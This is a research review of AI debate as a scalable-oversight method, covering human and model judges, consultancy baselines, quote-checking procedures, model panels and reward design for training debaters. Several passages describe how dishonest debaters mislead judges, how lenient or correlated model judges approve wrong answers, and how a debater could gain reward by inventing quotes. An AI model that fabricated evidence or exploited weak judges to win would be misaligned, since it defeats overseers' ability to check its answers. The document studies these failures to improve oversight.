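### Claims about the real world

A judge can settle any question about a story by checking the story, but has no single text to rely on for real-world claims, and people often start with an opinion about them. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had 80 crowdworkers check claims using either retrieved passages or a language model's explanation of its verdict. People relied too much on the wrong explanations. Showing them one explanation of why the claim might be true and another of why it might be false reduced this problem, but they still did not do significantly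 better than people who read the retrieved passages.

In Si and colleagues' study, one model wrote both sides of the two-sided explanations and neither side answered the other, so this was not a debate. But the study did include a comparison with search results, which are a stronger baseline than consultancy and were missing from the other experiments on real-world claims.

One-sided persuasion can work well for both true and false claims. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. The models substantially raised or lowered belief as instructed, with no consistent advantage for the truth. However, debunking produced more of the large changes, and later corrections could undo the harm. Each conversation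 resembled a consultancy, because no one argued the other side.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) compared debate with consultancy on 121 claims about COVID-19, including one about whether cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. They surveyed 650 Americans and selected 68 as judges: 34 with mainstream views about the disease and 34 sceptics, who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. GPT-4o argued in three rounds, and the judges responded after each. They ran 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

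| Judges | Before and after debate | Before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate again led by about ten points overall, but its 4.7-point lead among sceptics could easily be due to chance. The apparent difference between the two groups is also uncertain, because it was not significant when tested directly in a statistical model (p = 0.13).

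The comparison between debate and consultancy has a serious flaw because the debate judges were a better group and had more practice. All 68 people judged consultancies first. Rahman and colleagues then chose 51 of them to judge debates, preferring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The two groups started out about equally accurate, which suggests they knew similar amounts about COVID-19, but careful readers may gain more from any exchange.

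The consultancy average also combines two very different results. Across the published results combined, judges were right in about 84% of sessions when the consultant defended the right answer, but in only 37% when it defended the wrong one. The overall figure is 60% because there were roughly equal numbers of each. If judges had responded the same way to a consultant that was right 70% of the time, they would have done as well as they did with debate. With one that was right 90% of the time, they would have reached about 79%. On this evidence, debate is most useful for claims on which the model is often wrong.

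Judges' confidence was also better calibrated after debate than after consultancy. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. The consultancy score is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always saying 50%.

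### Correcting mistaken beliefs

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reports experiments with 507 participants. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, such as exascale computers and mirror-image molecules. Each participant chose a statement, read three rounds of argument between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. A separate group questioned a single consultant instead.

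Among the 92 people who read a debate and then answered the same question again, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Among the 80 who talked to a consultant, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The debate group began well below the 50% accuracy expected from guessing, while the consultancy group began at about 50%. Some of the debate group's improvement could therefore have come from people guessing again, which would on average move accuracy back towards 50%. But of the 54 people who were wrong before the debate, 19 (35%) changed to the right answer, while only four of the 38 who were right (11%) changed to the wrong one. If people had been changing their answers at random, these rates would have been similar. In the consultancy group, 16 of the 39 who were wrong and 18 of the 41 who were right changed their answers, which is about what one would expect from an adviser that is right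 half the time.

The debates therefore probably corrected mistakes. How much better they were than consultancy is less certain, because the final gap of nine points has a margin of error of about 15 points either way. People's average confidence rose from 57% to 73% after consultancy, even though their accuracy slipped, and from 58% to 68% after debate.

After the debate, Carro and colleagues also asked 89 other people a different question on the same subject. These people answered correctly 58.4% of the time, which is not significantly better than guessing, so there is only weak evidence that a debate teaches people something more general.

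Judges in this study saw no checked quotes and were told not to consult outside sources. One debate was about whether the United States had restricted an existing market for supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. One side said that Concorde had begun commercial service in 1976, and the other said that no reliable supersonic airliner existed, so there was nothing to ban. An encyclopedia entry would have settled the disagreement, but the judge wasn't allowed to look one up and had to decide which side to believe.

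The design may also have made the truth unusually easy or hard to defend in some debates. Debaters had to stay consistent with a general position on their subject, so the false side sometimes had to deny something as well documented as Concorde. No outside expert checked the statements. The claim that 3D printing has enabled the fabrication of human organs counted as true, though an informed judge might dispute it.

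The same debates gave mixed results with model judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be due to chance, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of the larger models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so a debate could add little and could still mislead them. Carro and colleagues also instructed models to hold a true or a false general belief about each subject. Debate then significantly helped GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro but made little difference to three others. These debates did not include quotes, so the results are only a rough guide to how the same models would judge an exchange of evidence.

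### Groups of judges and confident judges

If one judge is unreliable, a developer can ask several. Suppose that three judges each have a probability p of being right and make their mistakes independently. The majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

Suppose three judges decide independently, each correct with probability p, and the majority verdict is taken. With p = 0.88, as in Khan and colleagues' debates, the majority is right about 96% of the time. With p = 0.61, it is right only about 66% of the time. Voting therefore helps more when the individual judges are already good.

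The experimental results are fairly consistent with this. When Khan and colleagues pooled up to six judgments of the same question and gave confident judges more weight, accuracy after debates rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. After their experiment, Carro and colleagues sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three. The majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting votes by confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%. Most of the improvement came from reading the debate, although Carro and colleagues present voting as the best of their group methods. Individuals from a largely overlapping pool were right 61.3% of the time after the debate, so an unweighted vote added about a point.

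Discussing the debate in groups didn't make people more accurate. Their accuracy was 63.0% before three to ten minutes of discussion and 62.2% after. When people discussed it with two language models instead, their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be chance. Independent votes are easier to collect and were at least as accurate.

A developer can also accept only confident verdicts and send the rest for further checking. In Khan and colleagues' debates with fixed transcripts, judges were at least 75% confident on 65% of questions and answered 94% of those correctly. Carro and colleagues' judges, who had only arguments to go on, were right 74% of the time when they were at least 75% confident. Raising the threshold to 85% left only 27.6% of the judgments and barely improved accuracy, to 75%. A developer therefore needs to test how well judges' confidence predicts their accuracy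 in each kind of debate.

### Why the results differ

The information gap explains much of the difference between the earliest results and the later ones. Parrish et al. let judges consult the story, and the arguments didn't help them. Michael et al. and Khan et al. hid the story, so judges depended on what the debaters chose to reveal, and an opponent could reveal what a consultant would have withheld.

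Judges also had very different amounts of practice. Khan and colleagues' judges practised for weeks, Michael and colleagues' judges received feedback after each session, and Rahman and colleagues' judges averaged nearly nine debates each after several consultancies. Carro and colleagues' judges read one debate. Accuracy after debate falls in the same order, from 88% to 84%, 70% and 58%. Practice can't be the whole explanation, because the questions and the evidence also differed between the studies.

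Prior beliefs probably lowered the last two figures. In 91% of Michael and colleagues' debates, the judge started within five points of 50%. By contrast, Rahman and colleagues deliberately recruited people with firm opinions, and many of Carro and colleagues' participants began with a mistaken belief about the whole subject.

Finally, the debaters differed in skill. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debate with GPT-4 had no advantage over consultancy. A few months later, Khan and colleagues found a ten-point advantage using GPT-4-Turbo with 16 drafts to choose from. This is the only one of the four explanations that anyone has tested by changing the debaters and keeping most other conditions the same. Carro and colleagues used a much stronger model and still saw lower accuracy, perhaps because their debaters could not show the judge any evidence.

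The studies also differ in how closely they resemble an exchange of quotes and counter-quotes.

| Study | Evidence the judge saw from both sides | Where it came from | Could the judge open the source? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, both experiments | Extracted snippets | One story | Yes, for a limited time |
| Michael and colleagues | Verified quotes | One story | No |
| Khan and colleagues | Quotes labelled verified or unverified | One story | No |
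| Si and colleagues, two-sided condition | A model's explanations | No quotes required | No |
| Rahman and colleagues | Highlighted evidence with web addresses | Web search, expanded by GPT-4o | No |
| Carro and colleagues | Arguments only | The debaters' own knowledge | No |

None of these experiments tested verified quotes and counter-quotes on claims that had to be checked on the open web. Rahman and colleagues came closest by collecting 15 search results for each claim, making sure that some supported the false side, and letting both sides cite them. But they had GPT-4o expand the search engine's short extracts, so a highlighted passage could contain GPT-4o's words instead of the page's. They also don't describe checking the wording against the page.

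The missing experiment matters because a story is a complete and trustworthy record of its own events. If the two sides quote contradictory passages from it, the judge only has to work out how they fit together. On the web, one of the sources may be wrong. The results from hidden stories show that people can use opposing quotes well when they all come from a source people have reason to trust.

### Laying out the exchange

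In most of these experiments, the two debaters write their opening statements at the same time. Carro and colleagues avoided having one side answer the other within a round because an earlier experiment had found that this favoured the second speaker. A protocol built on counter-quotes can't avoid this advantage entirely, because the opponent has to see a quote before answering it. The protocol could give the proponent a short final reply. It could also have both sides submit their first quotes together, with the opponent working from the claim alone, and let them answer each other in the next round.

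The time a debater takes can influence the judge. Michael and colleagues noticed that the dishonest debater often took longer to write, so they waited until both speeches were ready before showing them to the judge. They also listed all the quotes beside the transcript in the order they appeared in the story, which helped judges see how the passages fitted together. Sorting quotes from web sources by date might help in the same way.

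The best number of turns for human judges is still unclear. Among Michael and colleagues' misjudged debates, 25% ended after a single round and another 8% ended right after the judge switched sides, which gave the debaters no chance to respond. They suggested requiring another round in both cases. In Khan and colleagues' survey, no judge usually decided after the first round, and 44% wanted more than three. For model judges, extra turns have done little to improve accuracy. Khan and colleagues saw the best accuracy after one or two rounds, and *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reports the same accuracy for one turn as for two. Two rounds and a short closing reply seem a reasonable starting point for human judges, since each side can then present evidence, answer the other's, and correct a misreading.

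Khan and colleagues found that judges of debates were equally accurate whether or not they could ask questions. A good opponent will usually raise the obvious questions anyway. Without questions from the judge, the transcript is fixed, so several judges can read the same one and vote. In consultancy, the judge has to ask the questions because there is no opponent to raise them.

Time limits seem to matter less than one might expect. In Parrish and colleagues' pilot tests, judges did about equally well with 60, 90 or 120 seconds, although all three are short for a 5,000-word story. Rahman and colleagues' sessions took about 11 minutes. Limiting the length of the arguments is probably better than hurrying judges, because it saves time without encouraging them to skip the quotes.

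Researchers hide the source from the judge to learn how much debate can help someone who can't check it, but a developer who wants the right verdict has no reason to do so. Clickable quotes like Parrish and colleagues' snippets could open a web page or a trial report at the quoted passage.

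## Using a model as judge or auditor

The human judges in Rahman and colleagues' study spent about 11 minutes on each debate. At that pace, 100,000 verdicts would take more than 18,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work for nine people. A developer who wants to train models on debate outcomes may need that many verdicts, and copies of a language model running in parallel can produce them in hours.

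Human ratings also go out of date during training. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) points out that developers typically collect ratings in advance, so as training goes on, the ratings apply to answers the model no longer gives. A model judge can rate each new answer as it appears.

A model can give the verdict itself or do only part of the judging. As an auditor, for example, it can decide what each quote establishes and leave the verdict to a person or a fixed rule. In either role, it may be too lenient, favour whichever side it reads first, or give a neutral verdict when the evidence is decisive. It may also share the debaters' mistakes, which is harder to notice because it and the debaters then agree.

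### Early tests with weaker judges

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) reports a large early test of debate at Google DeepMind. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides of two-choice questions from nine datasets. The judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro itself and three weaker models: Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. In three of the datasets, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not, and software checked their quotes. In the other six, the judge saw everything the debaters saw.

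Debate beat consultancy on every type of task, although consultancy is a weak baseline. When the article was hidden, every judge except Gemma 7B, the weakest, also did better with a debate than without help. Khan and colleagues' model judge had likewise done better with a debate when the stories were hidden. But every judge did better when given the article than when given a debate.

When nothing was hidden, debate helped much less. In the collections without images, GPT-3.5 gained a little over answering alone (p = 0.037) and Gemini 1.0 Pro did not gain significantly. Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse with a debate than alone.

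Kenton and colleagues also looked separately at cases where the model argued for the answer it would have chosen itself, which is closer to how developers would use debate in training. When a lone consultant had chosen the wrong answer, judges usually believed it. When an opponent argued back, judges rejected many more of the wrong answers, but also more of the right ones. Rejecting some right answers is often worthwhile in training if it means rejecting more wrong ones, because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it.

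Many of the judges favoured the first or the second answer regardless of its content, and this bias was stronger in debates than in the other conditions. Khan and colleagues had judged each debate twice with the order swapped to correct for this, which doubles the number of judgements. Kenton and colleagues found that using both orders made no significant difference to accuracy, and suggested choosing the order at random. Random ordering is fair to both sides on average, but the order can still decide an individual verdict.

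### Judges that approve wrong answers

In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported mostly negative results from debates about programming tasks and visual puzzles. Each debater proposed its own solution, and the judge could find both solutions right, both wrong, or only one right. GPT-5-nano was far too lenient when it judged debates between larger GPT-5-mini debaters on the programming tasks.

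| What the judge saw | Wrong solutions it approved |
|---|---|
| Two solutions, no arguments | 30% |
| Two solutions, each defended separately | 39% |
| Two solutions and a debate between their authors | 90% |

When both solutions were wrong, the judge was right 62% of the time after separate defences but only 11% after a debate. Elasky and Nakasako think that when two confident debaters answer each other's objections, the judge concludes that one of them must be right. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of their 16 comparisons and better in one. Showing the judge the solutions without any arguments worked about as well as any other format, or better.

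An exchange of quotes can lead to the same mistake if the opponent has to defend an answer of its own. Suppose that Supplement S has no effect on colds, but the proponent quotes a trial in which it halved them and the opponent quotes one in which it doubled them. A lenient judge will accept one of the two results. This is another reason to let the opponent attack the claim without defending an alternative.

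### When a critic helps

In Elasky and Nakasako's next study, with Goyal, a proposer wrote and defended a solution, and a second model, the critic, was free to agree or disagree and explained why. The judge saw the task, the solution and both sets of arguments. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its solution without a critic. Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages performance on right and wrong solutions so that a judge can't score well by approving everything.

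The researchers also read samples of the transcripts to see whether the judge had worked through the problem on its own or only summarised what the others had written. The table shows how often the judge did its own checking when its verdict was correct.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with a critic | Judge checked, without critic → with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
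| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) | 99% → 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic wrote. In the two pairings without a gain, the critic was no better at this than the judge alone, and the judge checked less when there was a critic. The critic could solve more of the tasks than the judge in all five pairings, so being the stronger model overall was not enough for it to help.

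Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong solutions. In the three successful pairings, judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong solutions and rejected about as many correct ones as before. The critic's first message produced nearly all the gain. Further rounds changed few verdicts, so a developer who only needs a verdict can stop after one critique.

Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal write in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post about the same experiments, that debate helped when the judge was above a capability threshold. This is hard to separate from the first explanation because more capable judges also check more. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) also suggests that very weak judges struggle with arguments. It compares debate with a procedure in which two models work through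 their disagreement step by step until they agree. The weakest judge did 6.3% better with this procedure than with debate, but two stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse.

A judge can test an objection about code or a puzzle by working through the program or the pattern, which isn't possible for most factual claims. For example, a judge who reads a counter-quote about a drug trial can compare it with the claim but can't rerun the trial.

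### The Tribunal

The Tribunal, which Pavlíček and colleagues published in November 2026, comes closest to testing a quote procedure in which a model decides. It divides the work between several calls to a language model, and a program makes the final decision.

An advocate reads the claim and a packet of passages, and looks for the best case that the evidence supports. A challenger reads the same packet and looks for contrary evidence, missing qualifications and errors of context. Each submits findings, and each finding contains one or more quotes and states whether they support or refute the claim. The two work separately, so the challenger never sees the advocate's quotes.

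The program then drops any quote that doesn't occur word for word in its passage. An auditor reads the claim, the passages and the remaining quotes, but doesn't see who offered a quote or for which side. It decides whether the quotes show that the claim is true, show that it is false, or do neither. Pavlíček and colleagues hid those details because of evidence that a model's judgment moves towards an earlier score it has been shown, even when it is told to disregard that score.

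The program admits a finding only if the auditor's reading matches what the advocate or challenger said the quotes showed, and the finding satisfies further rules about dates, numbers and scope. The admitted findings then determine the verdict.

| Admitted findings | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Some support the claim, none refute it | Supported |
| Some refute the claim, none support it | Refuted |
| Some on each side, and nothing resolves the conflict | Conflicting |
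| None | The Tribunal abstains |

This setup tests whether verdicts improve when quotes are checked and the auditor doesn't know whether the advocate or the challenger offered them. It is not a full debate with counter-quotes, because the advocate and challenger may each report evidence for either side and neither answers the other.

The test used 300 claims from AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims that professional fact-checkers have investigated. Of these, 105 were supported, 105 were refuted, 45 lacked enough evidence and 45 had conflicting evidence. Each packet usually held eight passages, and nobody could search for more. Some were answers that human annotators had written about the claim, and the others came from unrelated claims. Quotes from the annotators' answers are easier to interpret than quotes from web pages, because an annotator has already extracted the relevant point.

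### One claim through the procedure

One claim was that "tourism forms 24% of Kenya's GDP". The correct verdict was "refuted", and the packet contained three answers that put the share at 10%, 10.9% and 8.2%.

In the version of the Tribunal that used the model Qwen 3.5 27B in every role, the advocate and the challenger each quoted all three figures as refuting the claim. The quotes matched the packet. The auditor, which wasn't told what the quotes were meant to show, also concluded that they contradicted the claim. It recorded that the figures covered 2017 to 2020.

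The program then rejected the findings because the claim gave no date, and one of its rules requires any claim that compares numbers to state the period. With no findings admitted, the Tribunal abstained. Five other versions with different combinations of models also abstained, although three of the single judges had refuted the claim after just reading the packet.

The rule has a sensible purpose, since a figure from 2008 may be weak evidence for or against a claim made in 2026. Here it was too strict, because no plausible change over a few years would turn 10% into 24%. Such rules blocked 6% to 15% of the proposed findings, depending on the version.

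### What the Tribunal added

The main comparison used one small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, in every role. The voting method ran the same judge five times with the passages in different orders and took the majority verdict. The combined procedure used the Tribunal's verdict when the Tribunal reached one, and the judge's verdict otherwise.

| Procedure | Right verdicts out of 300 | Tokens per claim | Seconds per claim |
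|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 186 | 3,754 | 46 |
| Vote of five | 196 | 18,678 | 192 |
| Tribunal alone | 164 | 17,244 | 111 |
| Judge plus Tribunal | 195 | about 21,000 | 157 |

On its own, the Tribunal did worse than a single judge because it abstained on 132 claims. Pavlíček and colleagues counted each abstention as a verdict of "not enough evidence", which was often wrong, and the single judge had been right on 63 of those claims. When the Tribunal reached a verdict, it was right 78% of the time. The combined procedure corrected 16 of the single judge's verdicts but got seven claims wrong that the judge had got right. Its overall gain of three percentage points is barely distinguishable from zero.

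The Tribunal got none of the 45 conflicting claims right. It can return a verdict of "conflicting" only when the auditor accepts evidence on both sides, which happened in just two of the 958 verdicts across all its versions. These claims were hard for every procedure, as the single judge got only seven right and the vote got six. Even so, an exchange of opposing quotes should be most useful when credible sources disagree, and the Tribunal almost never detected such a disagreement.

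The Tribunal's outcome depended mostly on which model acted as auditor. Two versions with the same auditor reached the same outcome on 85% to 95% of claims, even when their advocates and challengers differed. Two versions with the same advocate and challenger but auditors of different sizes agreed on only 72% to 75%. The Tribunal therefore worked much like a second judge that reads one set of quotes at a time.

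Pavlíček and colleagues also tried packets that contained only passages about other claims, where the right response is usually to reach no verdict. The single 9B judge still reached a verdict on 43 of the 300 claims, and the 9B Tribunal did so on 38. One claim was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. A passage about an unrelated story mentioned a prank website called React 365, and both the advocate and the challenger quoted it as refuting the claim. The quote was genuine, the auditor agreed that it refuted the claim, and the Tribunal returned "refuted". An auditor can't catch this kind of error if it makes the same mistake as the models that chose the quote.

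### Retreat to neutral verdicts

Two larger judges did worse than the small one on these 300 claims, mainly because they declined to decide more often. Qwen 3.5 27B was right on 156 and Google's Gemma 4 31B on 157. For example, one claim named two men who had received eight months in jail for throwing bacon at a mosque. The packet contained a passage that described the crime and the sentence but didn't name the men. The 9B judge accepted the claim, while both larger judges called the evidence insufficient.

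The larger models were following their instructions, which required evidence for the whole claim. The result shows that a developer has to specify how much of a claim a quote must cover, and then check how the chosen model applies that standard. It doesn't show that larger models are worse judges in general, because Pavlíček and colleagues developed the instructions with the 9B model and switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning.

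Debate can make judges more reluctant to take a side. *Debating Truth* describes DebateCV, a system in which one model defends a claim, another attacks it, and a moderator decides when to end the debate and gives the verdict. The paper also uses claims from AVeriTeC. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B wrongly returned each neutral verdict when using evidence from a search system.

| Procedure | Wrongly "not enough evidence" | Wrongly "conflicting" | Overall accuracy |
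|---|---|---|---|
| One judge, no debate | 4.5% | 12.6% | 45.6% |
| Debate, untrained moderator | 9.4% | 26.2% | 53.4% |
| Debate, trained moderator | 2.0% | 1.5% | 72.0% |

Debate raised accuracy but also doubled the false neutral verdicts. The first version of *Debating Truth* suggests that an untrained moderator avoids contradicting either debater. To train the moderator, the researchers ran debates about 3,068 claims with known verdicts. When the moderator gave a wrong verdict, another model wrote a justification for the right one, and the moderator learned from the corrected example.

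Training clearly cured the moderator's reluctance, but much of the gain in accuracy may not come from judging debates better. A single Llama judge trained on claims without any debate scored 70.2%, only 1.8 points below the trained moderator. The trained moderator also scored 65.0% when neither it nor the debaters received evidence. About three in five AVeriTeC claims are false, so a model can do well by learning to answer "refuted" more often. Developers should therefore test a trained judge on equal numbers of true and false claims.

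### Panels made from copies of one model

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so a panel of them may be less safe than it seems. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) used a panel of three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat to decide whether supplied evidence supported a claim. Ji told one copy to act as a sceptic, one as an advocate and one as an expert in the subject. Each gave its own verdict, read the others' arguments and answered again. A fixed rule then combined their votes.

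On six collections of claims, the panel's accuracy ranged from 8.5 points above a single judge's to 4.4 points below. Three of the six differences could easily have been chance. The comparison is also weak because the single judge was a different model, GPT-5 mini. When Ji used a reasoning model as the single judge, the panel's 8.5-point lead became a 1.3-point deficit. These figures therefore can't establish whether discussion helped.

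The second round added little. Ji measured how much each new argument differed in meaning from what the panel had already written, and the median was 0.068, where 0 means no difference. The order of speaking mattered more on some collections. On scientific claims, accuracy ranged from 73.2% to 81.2% depending on the order. Panels tended to reject claims when the sceptic spoke first and accept them when the advocate did.

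The advocate and the expert also made mistakes on mostly the same claims. The correlation between their errors ranged from 0.67 to 0.93, where 1 means they always erred together. The sceptic was more independent on two of the collections, but any two votes decided the outcome, so the other two could overrule it. Ji then tried seven rewrites of the instructions on 120 further examples. The panel got 49 of them wrong under the original instructions and under every rewrite.

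Pavlíček and colleagues measured shared errors in a way that allows for the fact that two accurate judges will often agree anyway. Let c be the share of claims on which both are right or both are wrong, and e the share one would expect if their errors were independent. Their measure is

κ = (c − e) / (1 − e),

which is 0 for independent errors and 1 when both err on exactly the same claims. The 9B judge and the 9B Tribunal both gave a verdict on 164 claims. They were both right or both wrong on about 87% of these, compared with the 63% expected from independent errors, so κ is 0.65. An auditor that made the same mistakes as the judge could seldom correct it.

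Using models from different companies may not stop a judge and auditor from sharing errors. The judges Qwen 3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B agreed more (κ = 0.78) than the two sizes of Qwen did (κ = 0.52). A Gemma auditor also shared at least as many errors with the 27B judge as a Qwen auditor of similar size did. Replacing the judge's verdicts helped most when a reluctant 27B judge was paired with a Tribunal that used the more decisive 9B auditor. This raised the judge's total from 156 to 186. The 9B judge had reached 186 alone, in a third of the time the 27B judge needed for a single reading.

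Developers should choose an auditor by measuring how its errors differ from the judge's. Adding copies of the same model won't help much if they all misread the same quote. Carro and colleagues found no significant gain from adding model judges to a panel.

### Spending the same budget on repeated readings

An exchange with several roles uses far more computation than one judgment, so it should be compared with a judge that reads the evidence several times. A vote of five judgments was as accurate as the judge plus Tribunal and used slightly fewer tokens. Unlike the vote, the Tribunal records which quotes led to each verdict, but nobody has yet checked whether those quotes justify the verdicts.

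Repeated readings are limited for the same reason that panels are. If the five readings had made independent mistakes and each had a 62% chance of being right on any claim, at least three would have been right on about 72% of claims, or 215 out of 300. The majority vote was right on 196. All five readings gave the same verdict on 200 claims, whereas independence would predict about 30. Some claims were consistently easy or consistently hard, so asking again changed few verdicts.

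Research on other tasks mostly favours repetition or a single reading over debate. Pavlíček and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Choi and colleagues that voting on the agents' first answers accounts for most of the benefit attributed to debate. In 2026, Tran and Kiela compared a single model with five multi-agent designs, using the same allowance of reasoning tokens. On questions that required combining several facts, the single model did at least as well as any of the five unless its source material was heavily corrupted. Another 2026 study that Pavlíček and colleagues cite found that debate scored 1.3 points higher than repeated answers for the same computation, but the difference was within the margin of error.

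The DebateCV results are more favourable to debate. The figures below are for untrained models using retrieved evidence. GPT-4o gave the verdicts, and the cheaper GPT-4o-mini debated.

| Procedure in *Debating Truth* | Accuracy | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 52.2% | $0.0062 |
| Vote of three | 54.4% | $0.0284 |
| Debate and moderator | 57.4% | $0.0211 |

Debate did slightly better than the vote for less money, which suggests that cheap debaters can be worth paying for if a stronger model decides. But the vote seems to have been a weak baseline, because with Llama 3.1 it did worse than a single judge. All three procedures also did worse than calling every claim false, which would be right for about 60% of the claims in this collection.

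Elasky and colleagues tested whether their critic helped only by adding computation. On the programming tasks, they replaced the critic with a second independent consultant, and the judge still did worse than with debate. This is good evidence that the critic did something a second advocate doesn't. They didn't compare the critic with asking the judge several times, and they left the equivalent test on the puzzles for later.

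### When opposing quotes add information

Opposing quotes help most clearly when the debaters have read something the judge hasn't, as in Kenton and colleagues' tests with hidden articles. Outside experiments, this happens when there is too much material for the judge to read, such as hundreds of pages of search results.

Counter-quotes can also help when the judge has the evidence but overlooks the important part. *Debating Truth* gives the example of the claim that New Zealand's abortion law does not require medical support for a baby born alive after an abortion. Parliament had rejected an amendment to add this requirement, and both a single judge and three judges deciding by vote took the rejection as support for the claim. The debater arguing against the claim quoted the part of the law that already required medical care. Parliament had rejected the amendment as redundant, and the moderator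 correctly refuted the claim. The researchers chose this example to illustrate their method, so it doesn't show how often counter-quotes correct a verdict.

An opponent can reveal much less when every model reads the same eight short passages, as in the main Tribunal experiment and Ji's panels. Neither gives good evidence that discussion improved verdicts more than repeated readings would have.

Access to more documents isn't enough if the models read them badly. In an earlier experiment by Pavlíček and colleagues, the Tribunal could search archived web pages, again with one 9B model in every role. On 100 new claims, it got 36 right, compared with 39 for a single judge, and used about 24 times as many tokens. Replacing the judge's verdict whenever the Tribunal reached one raised the total to 42. When the researchers read the reasoning behind the three extra correct verdicts, they found it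 sound for only one.

A developer can find out in advance whether a critic is likely to help. Elasky and colleagues recommend having the critic and the judge separately classify the same answers, whose correct verdicts are known, and checking whether the judge tests the critic's objections or merely repeats them. If the critic isn't clearly better than the judge, the money is probably better spent on more readings or a better judge.

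## Training the two sides to argue

Most of the debaters described so far followed instructions and did not learn from winning or losing. Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models, with the judge's decision as the reward. Using models as judges makes this training practical.

### From a verdict to a reward

A developer gives one copy of a model the proponent's role and another copy the opponent's. The copies debate a claim, software checks their quotes, and the judge gives its confidence that the claim is right. A program converts this confidence into a reward for each side. A reinforcement learning algorithm then makes the rewarded speeches more likely to recur, and the cycle repeats with another question. Both roles usually share parameters, so the model practises against itself, which researchers call self-play. The judge usually stays unchanged.

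If the judge's confidence in the proponent is p, a simple zero-sum scheme rewards the proponent with 2p − 1 and the opponent with 1 − 2p. At 75% confidence, the proponent gets +0.5 and the opponent gets −0.5. If a better counter-quote had cut that confidence to 30%, they would have received −0.4 and +0.4. Some developers use rewards of p and 1 − p instead, which gives 0.75 and 0.25 in the first case. These rewards add up to 1 instead of 0, but each side still gains what the other loses, so the best strategy is the same.

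A reward of +0.5 means little by itself, because some claims are easier to defend than others. The algorithm therefore has the model attempt the same speech several times. If four openings for one claim earn +0.5, +0.3, −0.1 and −0.3, the average is +0.1, so the algorithm makes the first two openings more likely and the other two less likely.

The developer can also heavily penalize a failed quote check. Suppose a side loses 1 point if its quote isn't in the named source, and the judge is again 75% confident in the proponent.

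| Result of the quote check | Proponent's reward | Opponent's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Both quotes pass | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| The proponent's quote fails | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| The opponent's quote fails | +0.5 | −1.5 |
| Both quotes fail | −0.5 | −1.5 |

With this penalty, the game is no longer exactly zero-sum. The developer could make it zero-sum again by giving the lost point to the other side, but that would reward a debater for an error that software found.

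The penalty has to be larger than what a debater can gain by inventing a quote. If an honest quote would leave the judge 40% confident and an invented one would raise this to 75%, the debater gains 0.7 points by inventing it. A penalty of 1 is then enough if the software catches every invented quote, but not if it catches only half. A very large penalty might teach a debater to quote as little as possible, because genuine quotes sometimes fail the check when software misreads a PDF. Removing failed quotes before the judge reads the debate allows a smaller penalty, since invented quotes that are caught can no longer raise the judge's confidence.

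### What opposition should teach the proponent

Suppose the proponent can either quote the small trial to claim that Supplement S halves the risk of a cold, or say that the largest trial found little effect. The confidence figures in this example are invented.

| Claim | Judge's confidence with no opponent | Judge's confidence after a good counter-quote |
|---|---|---|
| S halves the risk | 90% | 15% |
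| The largest trial found little effect | 85% | 80% |

A proponent that trains without an opponent learns to make the first claim, because the judge is slightly more confident in it. With a good opponent, the first claim earns −0.7 and the second +0.6, so the proponent learns to make claims that survive opposition. The second claim still does better if the opponent finds the larger trial in only one debate out of ten, because the judge's average confidence is then 82.5% for the first claim and 84.5% for the second.

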